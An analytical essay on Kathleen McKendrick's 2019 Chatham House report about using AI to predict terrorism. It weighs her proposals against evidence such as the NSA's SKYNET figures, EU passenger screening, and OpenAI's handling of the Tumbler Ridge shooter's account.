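# Kathleen McKendrick's Chatham House report on AI prediction and counterterrorism (2019)

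## The report and the uses of AI it describes

*Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) is a research paper on whether liberal democracies may use machine learning to predict terrorism. Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, published it on 9 August 2019. Its author, Kathleen McKendrick, was then a British Army major. She is a chartered engineer who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan and had taught counterterrorism to NATO personnel in Ankara. In 2017–18 she was the Army's visiting research fellow in the institute's International Security Department. She consulted most of her sources in 2018. Chatham House states in the paper that it expresses no opinions of its own and that its authors are responsible for theirs.

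McKendrick starts from the premise that states would rather stop an attack than manage its aftermath. But guards, security checks, arrests and limits on movement use scarce resources and restrict people's rights. She argues that good prediction would let the authorities apply these measures to fewer people and places. She concludes that predictive AI is not wrong in itself, and that a state might legitimately use it, and might even give it wider access to public data, if the state tests the models first and strictly controls what happens to the data.

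### How a predictive model works

Predictive AI here means machine learning models that infer from data who may be involved in terrorism, who may be drawn to it, or where and when an attack may happen. Developers build such a model from past cases rather than writing its rules themselves. They describe each case by measurable features and usually attach the known outcome. For phone users, the features might be the number of calls made at night and the towns visited, and the outcome might be whether the user turned out to be a courier for a terrorist group. A training program adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores for the past cases match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The model then scores new phone users by how closely their patterns resemble the couriers'. The system's operators choose a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. A lower threshold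 catches more couriers but also flags more people who are not couriers.

McKendrick distinguishes AI prediction from "big data" analytics, a wider field that includes an analyst's searches of a large database. Unlike an analyst, who has to know what to search for, a model can pick out a combination of features that nobody thought to look for.

The measures of a model's mistakes are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the model correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, and it matters most to an officer working down a list of names. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait. The rarer the trait, the larger the share of innocent people on the list. McKendrick loosely describes precision as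 the number of false alarms. Validation means testing a model on data that its developers did not use to build it, to measure its errors overall and for different groups.

### From suspects to whole populations

Security services have traditionally worked outwards from a known suspect or a half-discovered plot to the people connected with it. In this suspect-led investigation, as McKendrick describes it, investigators get access to a person's data only if that person has a link to an existing inquiry. In population-wide analysis, software examines the routine data of many people, most of them under no suspicion, for patterns that set a small group apart or that tend to precede an attack. McKendrick thinks that advances in AI have only recently made this plausible, helped by the many digital traces an average person now leaves. Her whole argument depends on this change, because a state that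 adopts population-wide analysis needs data about people it has no reason to suspect, and can no longer justify access by pointing to anything those people did.

Much of the data used is metadata, which describes a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where, but doesn't include its content. McKendrick also lists internet connection records, location, purchases and social media activity. Bulk data are large datasets about people, most of whom are of no interest to the authorities. When documents on British agencies' "bulk personal data sets" came out, the campaign group Privacy International said the agencies had accepted that this was true of the data they held (The Intercept, 2016). The group's legal officer said the data could include medical records, financial data and the petitions a person had signed.

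In Europe, the law requires surveillance of this sort to be necessary and proportionate. A measure is necessary if it serves its aim and restricts rights no more than the alternatives would, and proportionate if its benefit outweighs its harm to rights. Critics also fear function creep, in which a power or dataset justified for one purpose comes to be used for others.

### The uses in the 2019 paper

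Academic researchers have worked extensively on forecasting when and where terrorist attacks will happen. The simplest models use records of past attacks and rely on an "aftershock" effect, also seen in burglary, in which one event raises the chance of another soon afterwards. McKendrick calls the resulting predictions "surprisingly accurate" but gives no figure. Other models add outside conditions, such as a country's politics.

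Academic and business researchers built EMBERS (Early Model-Based Event Recognition using Surrogates) with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It combined the results of several separate models to forecast disease outbreaks and civil unrest, using news feeds, blogs, Twitter posts, event pages and data from restaurant booking applications. It was a working research system, and McKendrick judged some of its results prescient. But EMBERS is weak evidence that anyone can forecast a plot by two or three people who are hiding their intentions. Such a plot is much harder to see than an epidemic or a wave of protest, which involves large numbers of people who leave traces without meaning to.

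The boldest claim came from a start-up, PredictifyMe, which said in 2015 that its model could predict suicide attacks with 72 per cent accuracy from more than 170 data points. McKendrick notes that the claim is impossible to validate and that the company later collapsed. Even if the figure were correct, it would be of little help in judging the model, because it could mean either that the model predicted 72 per cent of attacks or that 72 per cent of its warnings were followed by an attack. A model that issued a warning every day would do very well by the first measure.

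Other tools are used to find people who may be drawn to terrorism and dissuade them. One is the Redirect Method, developed by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. It identifies users of video-sharing sites who may be receptive to propaganda from groups such as Islamic State and steers them to videos with a credible counter-narrative. McKendrick presents it as ongoing but reports no results. Picking the wrong person does little harm, since they only see a video they did not ask for. Facebook had also begun to scan its users' posts for suicide risk, and McKendrick suggests that companies could adapt such tools to gauge susceptibility to violent extremism, though this was only an idea in 2019.

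Ranking people whom the authorities already know about is closer to suspect-led investigation. Before a suicide bomber attacked Manchester in 2017, an experimental algorithm had classed him as a subject of interest who merited closer investigation. McKendrick's source is David Anderson's independent assessment of the reviews by MI5, the domestic security service, and the police after that year's attacks. She does not describe the data the algorithm used. The case is the closest her paper comes to a correct prediction about an individual attacker, though the flag did not prevent the bombing. It is also only one case, and its value depends on how many other people the algorithm flagged, which she does not say.

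Some population-wide screening was already routine by 2019. Algorithms used air passengers' booking and travel records to assess the risk they posed. Banks ran AI over their customers' payments because the law requires them to report suspicious transactions. The analysis of communications was less established. Leaked documents described SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly searched Pakistani phone metadata for terrorist couriers. US immigration officials had dropped a plan to vet visa applicants by machine learning. In research, linguists and psychologists had used software to estimate from a text how radical or aggressive its writer was. McKendrick foresaw that such analysis could let a machine "understand" private messages without an analyst reading them.

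The last use, flagging extremist content, was the most visible to the public. Social media companies used a mix of software and human moderators to find this content, then remove it or close the accounts behind it. Governments had pressed them to do this, and the British government had produced a blocking tool for firms too small to develop their own.

The report's examples are weaker evidence that AI can predict terrorism than they first appear. The deployed systems screened passengers, payments and posts for closer attention, while the tools meant to predict an attack or identify an attacker were experimental, academic or impossible to check. McKendrick acknowledges that her cases "hint at the possibilities, rather than providing any credible proof of concept".

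### Companies and the police

Private companies appear throughout the report because they hold the data. McKendrick observes that in countries where governments work under strict legal duties, firms have had much more freedom in how they use their customers' information, so technology companies started a large share of the publicised efforts to predict terrorism. Some firms also sell data to agencies that could not lawfully collect it themselves. She worries that this leaves important decisions with organisations that are not clearly accountable to anyone. She also objects that when a platform closes an account for breaking its rules, it may delete evidence that an investigator would want.

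McKendrick's example is the murder of Fusilier Lee Rigby, a British soldier, in London in May 2013. A social media platform had closed 11 accounts linked to one of the two attackers. According to McKendrick, one of those accounts contained an exchange that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee described as the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack. It did not reach the authorities in time. The platform had found enough to enforce its own rules, so the failure was less in detection than in what followed. McKendrick thinks common standards for testing models would help by giving agencies and companies more reason to trust each other's findings. She also raises the possibility of legally requiring companies to report.

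A case from British Columbia shows the same gap thirteen years later, this time with an AI company. In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The reports do not call the shooting terrorism, but OpenAI faced the same decision that platforms face with suspected terrorists. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the suspect's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible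 and imminent planning" of violence.

About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the law firm Edelson summarises in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Once the suspect's name was public, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and reported that to the police too.

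O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to loosen its own referral criteria some months before her letter. A referral no longer requires the user to have discussed a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess hard cases. She said the company would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated system.

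In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). Sharma also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report*, 2026). By the end of October OpenAI was contesting an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

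The reviewers in June 2025 had to decide without the hindsight that now makes the case for a referral look overwhelming. O'Leary does not say how many other accounts looked similar and led to nothing. Under a looser rule, the company will refer more people like Van Rootselaar to the police, but also more people who were only venting or writing fiction. This is the same threshold problem, and here a company chooses the threshold.

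### What agencies do with AI in 2026

Intelligence agencies disclose little, so accounts of their current practice mix fact with inference. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) is the fullest recent account for Britain, and it rests partly on the agencies' own statements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that their officers used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in very large datasets, and that they relied on private companies to do it. In July 2025 the British government followed with a further £330 million over four years for its National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs start-ups.

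Privacy International infers the more alarming uses. It thinks it likely that British agencies use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements, and identify targets. It acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions about what other countries do and what the tools can do. In a companion article, *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, it adds that it extrapolated from British police forces, whose use of AI is better documented. The article also describes a shift from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, which it compares to moving from spearfishing to trawling. McKendrick wrote about the same shift in 2019. Privacy International offers good reasons to suspect that this shift has happened in Britain, but no direct evidence of a particular system that searches the population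 for terrorists.

Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, had access to classified files when he reviewed the country's two intelligence agencies, and he found more modest uses of AI. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, reported that neither agency relied on AI outputs for decisions. They used AI to speed up slow work, such as sorting large or unstructured data for a human analyst to examine. His public summary leaves out technical capabilities and operations, so it does not show whose data they sort. Both agencies are also small, and he judged them to be cautious, so larger services may well have gone further.

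*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, is a useful guide to the technology itself. The computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, who wrote it with the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman, edited the 2013 handbook from which McKendrick took much of her material on forecasting attacks. The two list many of the uses that she did. They write that AI can help predict the timing, place and targets of attacks, and can detect odd purchases, travel and payments, or flag posts that glorify terrorism or recruit for it. Nearly all of this describes what agencies can or may do, and the brief identifies no agency that does it. The evidence that agencies use AI operationally to forecast attacks is hardly better than it was in 2019.

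Message analysis has moved much further. Byman and Subrahmanian describe software that transcribes a phone call, translates the transcript and gives it a threat score. Language models now do the reading that McKendrick expected. The models in her paper learn from past cases of terrorism, which are few, whereas a language model learns from vast amounts of ordinary text. An agency can therefore use it to judge a message without first collecting hundreds of messages written by terrorists. The shortage of cases no longer prevents anyone from building such a tool, but it still makes the tool hard to validate, because a proper test needs messages from people whose later conduct is known.

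## McKendrick's case for regulated prediction

McKendrick calls the idea that AI could predict terrorism well "speculative but feasible" and does not claim that it can do so already. She asks what a liberal democracy should demand of such a technology before relying on it.

### Prediction as a limit on surveillance

States prevent attacks by deterring attackers or denying them the chance to act, and both approaches already depend on prediction. A police chief who posts officers at one railway station rather than another is making a forecast, as is an officer who decides which passenger to search. Terrorists try to defeat these forecasts by striking where nobody expects it, but prevention still requires forecasting. McKendrick's question is whether AI can improve on the forecasts officials already make.

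McKendrick describes counterterrorism as an optimisation problem, in which the state tries to give most citizens security while infringing their rights and freedoms as little as possible. Apart from the cost of preventive measures, she favours restraint on principle, because a democracy that restricts rights excessively or arbitrarily concedes a victory to the terrorists. The less accurate the prediction, the more people a measure has to cover to reach the few who pose a threat. If security staff know only that one of a thousand passengers is armed, they have to search all of them to be sure of finding the weapon, but if reliable information narrows the search to fifty, they can leave the other 950 alone. Better prediction would also help the state reserve force and restrictions for violent terrorists and take a conciliatory approach to people who are only vulnerable to radicalisation.

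Surveillance used to be expensive, which protected most people from it. A team of officers had to follow a suspect, and somebody had to listen to the tapped calls. McKendrick quotes a 2014 UN report on privacy, which found that cheaper technology and data storage had "eradicated" the financial and practical disincentives. She writes that a state should in principle need the same justification for watching someone however easy it becomes, but she fears that the temptation to expand surveillance may prove irresistible. After four terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, an official review called for a step change in the use of data to detect suspicious activity, including activity by people unknown to the security services. If money and staff no longer limit surveillance, something else has to, and she suggests a process for choosing whom to watch closely, with a success rate that officials can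 measure.

McKendrick's argument is attractive, but the gain in rights appears only if the state drops other measures as its predictions improve. A government that adds prediction to all its existing checks, cameras and searches restricts people more than before. Her proposals would require it to delete irrelevant data, but not to give up anything else. McKendrick also acknowledges that her approach means accepting the "wholesale collection and analysis" of some of citizens' data, which liberal democracies did not then accept for counterterrorism.

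### Regulating use as well as access

Laws on bulk data regulate who may obtain the data much more than what the holder may do with them. McKendrick wants to give agencies broader access to the less intrusive kinds of data about the public, including their own citizens, and to regulate directly how agencies use them. She would keep rules on access. Access and use must both be lawful, and a court can hardly decide whether access is necessary without knowing its purpose.

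McKendrick thinks that limits on access to data, on their own, can make predictive models less accurate and still leave misuse unchecked. Developers improve a model by combining several sources of data. An agency with only some of those sources may end up with a model that flags more innocent people, which does some harm to the privacy that legislators meant to protect. Access limits also do little to stop an official with lawful access from searching the data for a journalist's contacts, and they don't always keep the data out of government hands. Twitter, for example, barred government agencies from certain tools for analysing its users' posts, but other companies could still obtain the same data, and McKendrick considers such bans mostly rhetorical.

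Her main example is the legal line between foreign and domestic communications. Agencies have wider powers over foreign communications, including "discovery" powers to look for unknown threats. The line arose from the need to protect citizens from politically motivated surveillance. It made more sense when a telephone call ran along a dedicated channel. Internet traffic takes whatever route is convenient, so a message between two people in the same city may pass through a server abroad. The line also does not keep citizens' messages away from software. The United States hosts much of the world's internet infrastructure, and its National Security Agency uses automated procedures to filter out citizens' messages that it intercepts by accident. These procedures have to analyse the messages to discard them.

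The distinction between citizens and foreigners also causes problems between countries. A foreign company may refuse a request for data if the requesting agency treats the company's compatriots as legitimate targets. Two allied states could also evade their own rules by intercepting the communications of each other's citizens and sharing the results. McKendrick is equally sceptical of technical limits. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could reach only some of the communications that entered or left the country, and could analyse only a small percentage of those. She calls this kind of limit arbitrary because it has nothing to do with whether the surveillance is legitimate.

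McKendrick's complaint about misuse is stronger than her complaint about weak models. She writes that "More data builds better models", but she later quotes John Hollywood, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who found diminishing returns in predictive policing. She accepts that extra data do not always improve a prediction. She also gives little weight to the fact that an agency cannot misuse data it never had, which is an advantage of limiting access. A rule about use, by contrast, works only if inspectors can find out what a secret organisation is doing with the data it holds.

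### The conditions and an invented case

McKendrick attaches conditions to this wider access in several parts of the paper:

- Testers validate a model before anyone uses it, and check its accuracy for different groups.
- Software alone carries out the first stage of the analysis.
- The system deletes irrelevant data early, so that agencies do not store everything in case it proves useful.
- A person who understands the model's limits decides on any serious intervention. The output is a reason to look closer and never proof.
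- Technical controls restrict what each user can do, and audit records show what they did.
- Access to a dataset lasts only as long as that dataset has enough predictive value.

Suppose a government agency wants to find people who are about to go abroad to join a terrorist group. A contractor offers a model that looks for telling combinations of airline bookings and card payments. The agency first tests the model on records from earlier years. If the model misses most of the people who did leave, or wrongly flags members of one ethnic minority far more often than everyone else, the agency drops the project.

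McKendrick has good reason not to take the contractor's word. She cites a 2013 review of the software that American authorities used to assess offenders. For most of these tools, the reviewers found only one or two American studies of whether the predictions were valid, often done by the developers themselves. But she acknowledges that proper testing has drawbacks. Many commercial systems improve by learning as they run. An agency could not allow that, because the model would soon differ from the one that the testers had approved. The agency would have to update the model in stages, which might make it less useful. Testing also exposes old records about real people before anyone knows whether the model will be useful.

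Suppose the model passes and the live records arrive. One of them belongs to Tom, a nurse, who has bought a one-way ticket to a town near a war zone, emptied his savings account and bought a satellite phone. The software scores Tom and several million other people without any officer seeing their records. If a detective tries to look up her former husband's spending, the system blocks and logs the attempt, because it runs only approved models and doesn't allow searches for named people. The software finds nothing of interest about nearly everyone it scores and deletes their data. Tom scores above the threshold, so his records go to an analyst.

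The analyst discovers that Tom is about to start work for a medical charity and closes the case. If she had found no innocent explanation, she could have asked for permission to investigate him, but she would have needed grounds beyond the score. McKendrick recognises that human review is limited here, because nobody has time to recheck a pattern that software has found across millions of records. The analyst can check the facts about Tom, but can do much less to check whether the pattern that led to him means anything.

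A year later, reviewers run the model with and without the card payment data. If the model predicts just as well from the bookings alone, the agency loses access to the payment data.

These conditions would stop many bad projects, but McKendrick does not say how much predictive value is enough or name a body to decide. A government that set its own threshold could meet every condition with a poor model.

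### Her more contestable proposals

McKendrick also suggests centralising the work. Several agencies and companies now analyse data under different rules, and regulators struggle to keep up. A central system would be easier to regulate and could direct help or investigators to the right people. She concedes that separation keeps abuse contained and lets agencies check a finding against an independent source, but says agencies share so little intelligence that they have already lost much of the second benefit. Her better answer is that a single system does not need a single store of data. Agencies could run models on separate private datasets and combine only the results. That would reduce the damage from a leak, though it would still concentrate power in whoever controlled the results.

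McKendrick goes further and considers using one system for both terrorists and people at risk of radicalisation. She admits that the idea makes people uncomfortable "for good reasons", but argues that a sufficiently discerning system could demonstrably keep the two groups separate. It might also replace arrangements that require people to report one another, which can damage trust between them. She makes clear that her argument assumes a neutral, trustworthy and effective system. Without one, a teenager who needed a mentor might end up on a list of suspects, so a government should try this proposal last.

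A more modest idea of McKendrick's is to publish figures on how well predictive models perform. She imagines an airport that uses a model based on travel patterns, payment methods and physical signs of unease to select passengers for a thorough search. If the model halved the number of searches, the authorities could tell travellers, which might ease the suspicion that staff chose people by race. Good figures might also make foreign companies more willing to answer requests for data. She accepts that security would limit what an agency could publish, but thinks it could release overall results without describing its method. She also notes that bias is hard to remove from the data.

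Her airport example shows why an overall figure is not enough. Suppose staff used to search 1,000 people a month, 200 of them from a minority, and with the model they search 500, still including 200 from the minority. The number of searches has halved, but the minority's share has risen from 20 to 40 per cent. To reassure people about discrimination, the airport would have to publish results for each group.

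Her last suggestion is a statutory duty on companies to act against terrorism, under government oversight. It could include a duty to report, which might have helped in the Lee Rigby case. Such a law would at least make the government responsible for the rules, which legislators would write. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI applied its own criteria. But McKendrick does not discuss how companies would respond. A firm that risks a penalty for missing a dangerous user, but none for a needless report, will report too many people.

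### Later citations

*The (Non) Deus-Ex Machina* (2021), an article in *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism* on machine learning and domestic terrorism in the United States, cites McKendrick in three notes. One note refers to the pages where she describes models that forecast attacks. The article argues that security agencies expect too much of machine learning, and that current tools are poorly suited to counterterrorism because terrorism experts often have too little say in their development and use.

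The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT) cite McKendrick twice in *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), their guide for police and counterterrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia. Her paper is one of two sources for their list of the rights that AI most affects: privacy, freedom of thought and expression, and non-discrimination. They also cite her to support the point that the lack of an agreed definition of terrorism makes AI harder to use, referring to the pages where she warns that governments stretch the word "terrorist" for political purposes.

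UNICRI and UNCCT are more cautious than McKendrick about prediction itself. They expect algorithms that predict an individual's behaviour to remain "of very limited value", and prefer forecasts of general trends from anonymised or pseudonymised data. They also conclude that human rights law does not permit real-time monitoring of social media for leads, because such monitoring intrudes too far on people who are mostly innocent. This conclusion would rule out some of the population-wide analysis McKendrick has in mind.

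Craanen, Allen and Atamuradova (2025) summarise McKendrick's argument in one sentence of *Artificial Intelligence for Counter Extremism*, a review of 52 works for Hedayah, a counter-extremism centre in the United Arab Emirates. They report her view that AI may make counterterrorism more effective while respecting human rights, and that current regulation may hinder AI without protecting rights any better. They leave out her conditions, which makes her sound more enthusiastic than she is. They also cite a "McKendrick, 2024", but this is Joe McKendrick, who writes for Forbes.

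### Imagined threats and present powers

A broader objection to both McKendrick and the UN guide is that experts who describe what terrorists or software may soon be able to do can make new powers seem necessary now. The lack of evidence becomes a reason for precaution, and anyone who hesitates looks negligent. People then debate safeguards and better data without asking whether the state should have the power at all. UNICRI and UNCCT raise serious doubts about prediction, but they also write that it could "in some ways" be called the "Holy Grail" for security forces, and present the main problems as challenges that the authorities must overcome.

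McKendrick answers that it is useful to consider the drawbacks of a "speculative but feasible" technology, and how to regulate it, before it arrives. This is fair, because regulation tends to lag behind new technology, as she observes, and an agency that already depends on a system will resist giving it up. Her conditions would require a model to pass its tests before it is used, so an imagined benefit would not be enough. She also accepts that sufficiently accurate prediction may prove impossible.

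The objection is harder to answer for experiments. Developers need historical data about real people to show that a model works, so the state would have to grant some access before knowing whether it does. McKendrick would allow this only if there were a "reasonable chance" of a useful model, but she does not say who would judge that chance. She may also be too quick to assume that surveillance will grow whatever anyone decides, because legislators can refuse to allow it. UNICRI and UNCCT report that in April 2021 the European Commission proposed a general ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that included preventing a terrorist attack.

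## Can terrorism be predicted accurately enough?

McKendrick would let an agency use a predictive model only after it had passed its tests, so her argument depends on whether any model could pass them. Much of the evidence that none could comes from her own paper. Terrorists are very rare in any population. They take on different roles and reach them by different routes, so no definitive list of signs can show whether someone is involved. Their tactics also change fairly fast, so a model trained on the last decade's plots may not detect the next decade's. McKendrick accepts that machine learning works well across large populations but is a poor guide to what one person will do.

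McKendrick's best example is converts to Islam in Britain. A 2017 study by the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, covered Islamist terrorism in the UK from 1998 to 2015 and found that converts made up a larger share of offenders than of British Muslims. From its data, McKendrick calculated that under 0.03 per cent of male converts had a terrorism conviction, and that over 90 per cent of convicted terrorists were not male converts. If the police had treated every male convert as a suspect, they would have been wrong about at least 9,997 in every 10,000 and still have missed nine out of ten of those convicted. She does not state how many converts she assumed, but even if the true share of male converts with a conviction were ten times higher, the profile would be useless for picking out individuals.

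### SKYNET

The US programme SKYNET searched Pakistani phone metadata for couriers by their behaviour instead of a crude profile. National Security Agency (NSA) analysts described their tests of it in a leaked slide presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012). They started with seven phones that belonged to known couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership, and looked for phones used in similar ways among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. They used 80 features of each phone's calls and movements. For example, couriers travelled more often than typical users.

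The analysts tested the method by holding back one courier at a time, training the model on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checking whether it could find the missing courier. They assumed that 100,000 randomly chosen phones all belonged to innocent people. Their first model measured how far each phone was from the average courier. At the threshold that caught half the couriers, it wrongly flagged at least 20 per cent of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut that to 0.18 per cent. The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added the phone numbers they found that had "interesting" travel patterns to the training data. The false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

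A rate of 0.008 per cent applied to 55 million phones gives 4,400 wrong flags. McKendrick gets some 15,000 because she applies the rate to nearly the whole national population. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) puts that population at about 182 million, but the NSA had phone records for less than a third of that number. Even 4,400 is large compared with any plausible number of couriers. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, so the table below uses hypothetical numbers in its first column. It assumes recall of 50 per cent throughout.

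| Couriers among 55 million phones | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | about 10% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | about 0.5% |

The test was also too small to support such precise rates. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.008 per cent means eight wrong flags, and a true rate of half or double that could easily have produced the same number. Across Pakistan, the number of wrong flags could therefore be anywhere from about 2,000 to 9,000. The recall figure is even less certain, because half of seven couriers is three or four people. A true recall of 20 or 80 per cent could also have produced that result.

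Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raised a different problem in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*. He said the analysts trained the model on six couriers and all the ordinary phones, then asked it to pick out the seventh courier from those same phones. If so, the model had learned to treat those ordinary phones as innocent and would probably make more mistakes on phones it had never seen. The slides do not show whether the analysts used separate sets of ordinary phones for training and testing.

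When the analysts ran the model on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already NSA targets, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". This is some evidence that the model worked, but an NSA target is not necessarily a terrorist. Some of the 21 may also have been among the numbers taken from intelligence reports, in which case the model had already been trained on them. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts listed him as a member of al-Qaeda as well as an Al Jazeera employee. Nextgov notes that he often travelled to conflict areas to report, which would explain the pattern without any link to terrorism.

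McKendrick writes that the NSA purportedly used SKYNET in Pakistan in 2007. But the slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) are dated 5 June 2012, and the analysts call their results preliminary. The 2007 date probably comes from a misread security marking. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists a companion set of slides under 8 January 2007, which is the date of the NSA classification manual that staff cited on all kinds of documents. The same marking appears on an unrelated staff article in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, and NSA (2013) names the manual of that date as the one its new edition replaced.

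Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* goes much further than McKendrick, discussing the programme alongside a former NSA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". The slides contain no evidence that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score. McKendrick concludes that the model was not effective on its own, but that it shows seemingly harmless data can have predictive value. That seems right. With 1,000 couriers, the model would raise the chance that a given phone belonged to one from 1 in 55,000 to about 1 in 10. This might justify an analyst's time, but it is far too weak a basis for an arrest, let alone a missile strike.

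### McKendrick's reply to the sceptics

McKendrick hopes that models which combine several kinds of data will do better than crude profiles. Suppose the NSA had also had a second model, based on payment records, that caught half the couriers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. If the two models made unrelated mistakes, and the agency investigated only people whom both flagged, it would investigate 250 couriers and 44 other people. Precision would rise from 10 to 85 per cent, but the agency would miss three-quarters of the couriers.

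The two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A reporter or an aid worker who travels like a courier may well spend money like one. If the second model also flagged half of the 4,400 innocent people the first had flagged, 2,200 of them would stay on the list and precision would be back at 10 per cent. More data helps only if it separates the couriers from the people who resemble them, and a developer cannot know in advance whether it will.

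She also argues that an agency can measure a model's errors and compare them with those of other methods, which is harder to do with an officer's hunch. This is an advantage, but measuring errors requires cases with known outcomes. To estimate recall to within about ten percentage points, testers need roughly a hundred known terrorists of the relevant kind, and the NSA had seven known couriers. The records are also imperfect, because a terrorist whom nobody has discovered counts as innocent, and someone whom the police stop early may never do what the model predicted.

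McKendrick's last answer is that a flag should only prompt a person to look closer. This makes a wrong flag less harmful, but someone still has to check every flag. If each of SKYNET's 4,900 leads took two working days, checking them would occupy about 45 analysts for a year, and they would spend most of that time investigating innocent people. McKendrick acknowledges that a high false positive rate would probably make a model disproportionate if officials had to examine too many people, and writes that the problem "may be intractable, or it may improve".

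### Results from the field

The most useful operational figure comes from European air travel, where EU states compare passengers' booking records with police databases and set criteria, and a person reviews each match. The EU Court of Justice's June 2022 judgment on passenger records noted that, in 2018 and 2019, these reviews found the automated match to be wrong for at least five out of six people flagged. A precision of at most one in six is poor, but it is far better than the base rate of terrorism alone would suggest, partly because the system also covers serious crime and because finding people already on a list is much easier than predicting what a stranger will do. The reviewers caught the errors, as McKendrick would want, but the figure leaves out the dangerous passengers the system missed.

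US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted machine learning models to search the internet for information on visa applicants, but by May 2018 it had abandoned the idea because nobody could supply a system ready for use. The agency therefore never measured an error rate, and its failure to find a supplier is weak evidence about what is possible with today's language models.

The New York Police Department's Domain Awareness System connects 3,000 cameras with other sensors. According to an appraisal that McKendrick cites, it had flagged several packages as suspicious, all of them false alarms.

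Chicago's police tried to predict gun violence, which is far more common than terrorism. In 2013 they listed 426 people whom an algorithm rated at highest risk. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation and found that people on the list were neither more nor less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. McKendrick reads the evaluation as a criticism of how the police used the list, not of the predictions. It is certainly a warning that a prediction achieves little without an effective response. The arrests may also mean that officers used the list to look for suspects. If they did, arrest records would make the list seem more accurate than it was.

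### Recent research on language

Researchers report much higher accuracy when they study what people write. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) at QinetiQ, a British defence company, tested a system that analysts might use to track a person's statements over time. They took 839 quotations by 48 people from the online collection Wikiquote, and three raters classed 681 as centrist, 130 as extremist and 28 as terrorist. They used politicians to stand in for the general population and added Islamic campaigners against violence so that the model would not flag every mention of Islam. An encoder turned each quotation into 512 numbers representing its meaning, and a classifier learned to separate the categories. It detected 97 per cent of the terrorist quotations and 81 per cent of the extremist ones. In the terrorism test, it also wrongly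 flagged about 5 per cent of the other quotations.

If half of the quotations had been terrorist ones, 95 per cent of the flags would have been right. In the actual dataset, where about 3 per cent were, the figure would be about 40 per cent. If an agency used a classifier with the same error rates on a million people, 100 of them terrorists, it would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about 50,000, so about one flag in 500 would be right. Only the base rate differs between these cases, so a high score on a balanced or hand-picked dataset is weak evidence of how useful the flags would be in a whole population.

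The selection also makes the task easier, because politicians talk mostly about politics, whereas the public also jokes, swears, quotes films and argues about the news. The terms most typical of the terrorist quotations referred to the twin towers and other places that terrorists had attacked, so some of these quotations must date from after those attacks. When Lane and colleagues tested a quotation, they left it out of the training data but kept the speaker's other quotations, so the model could learn how a particular person talks. There were only 28 terrorist quotations, so missing one more would lower the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

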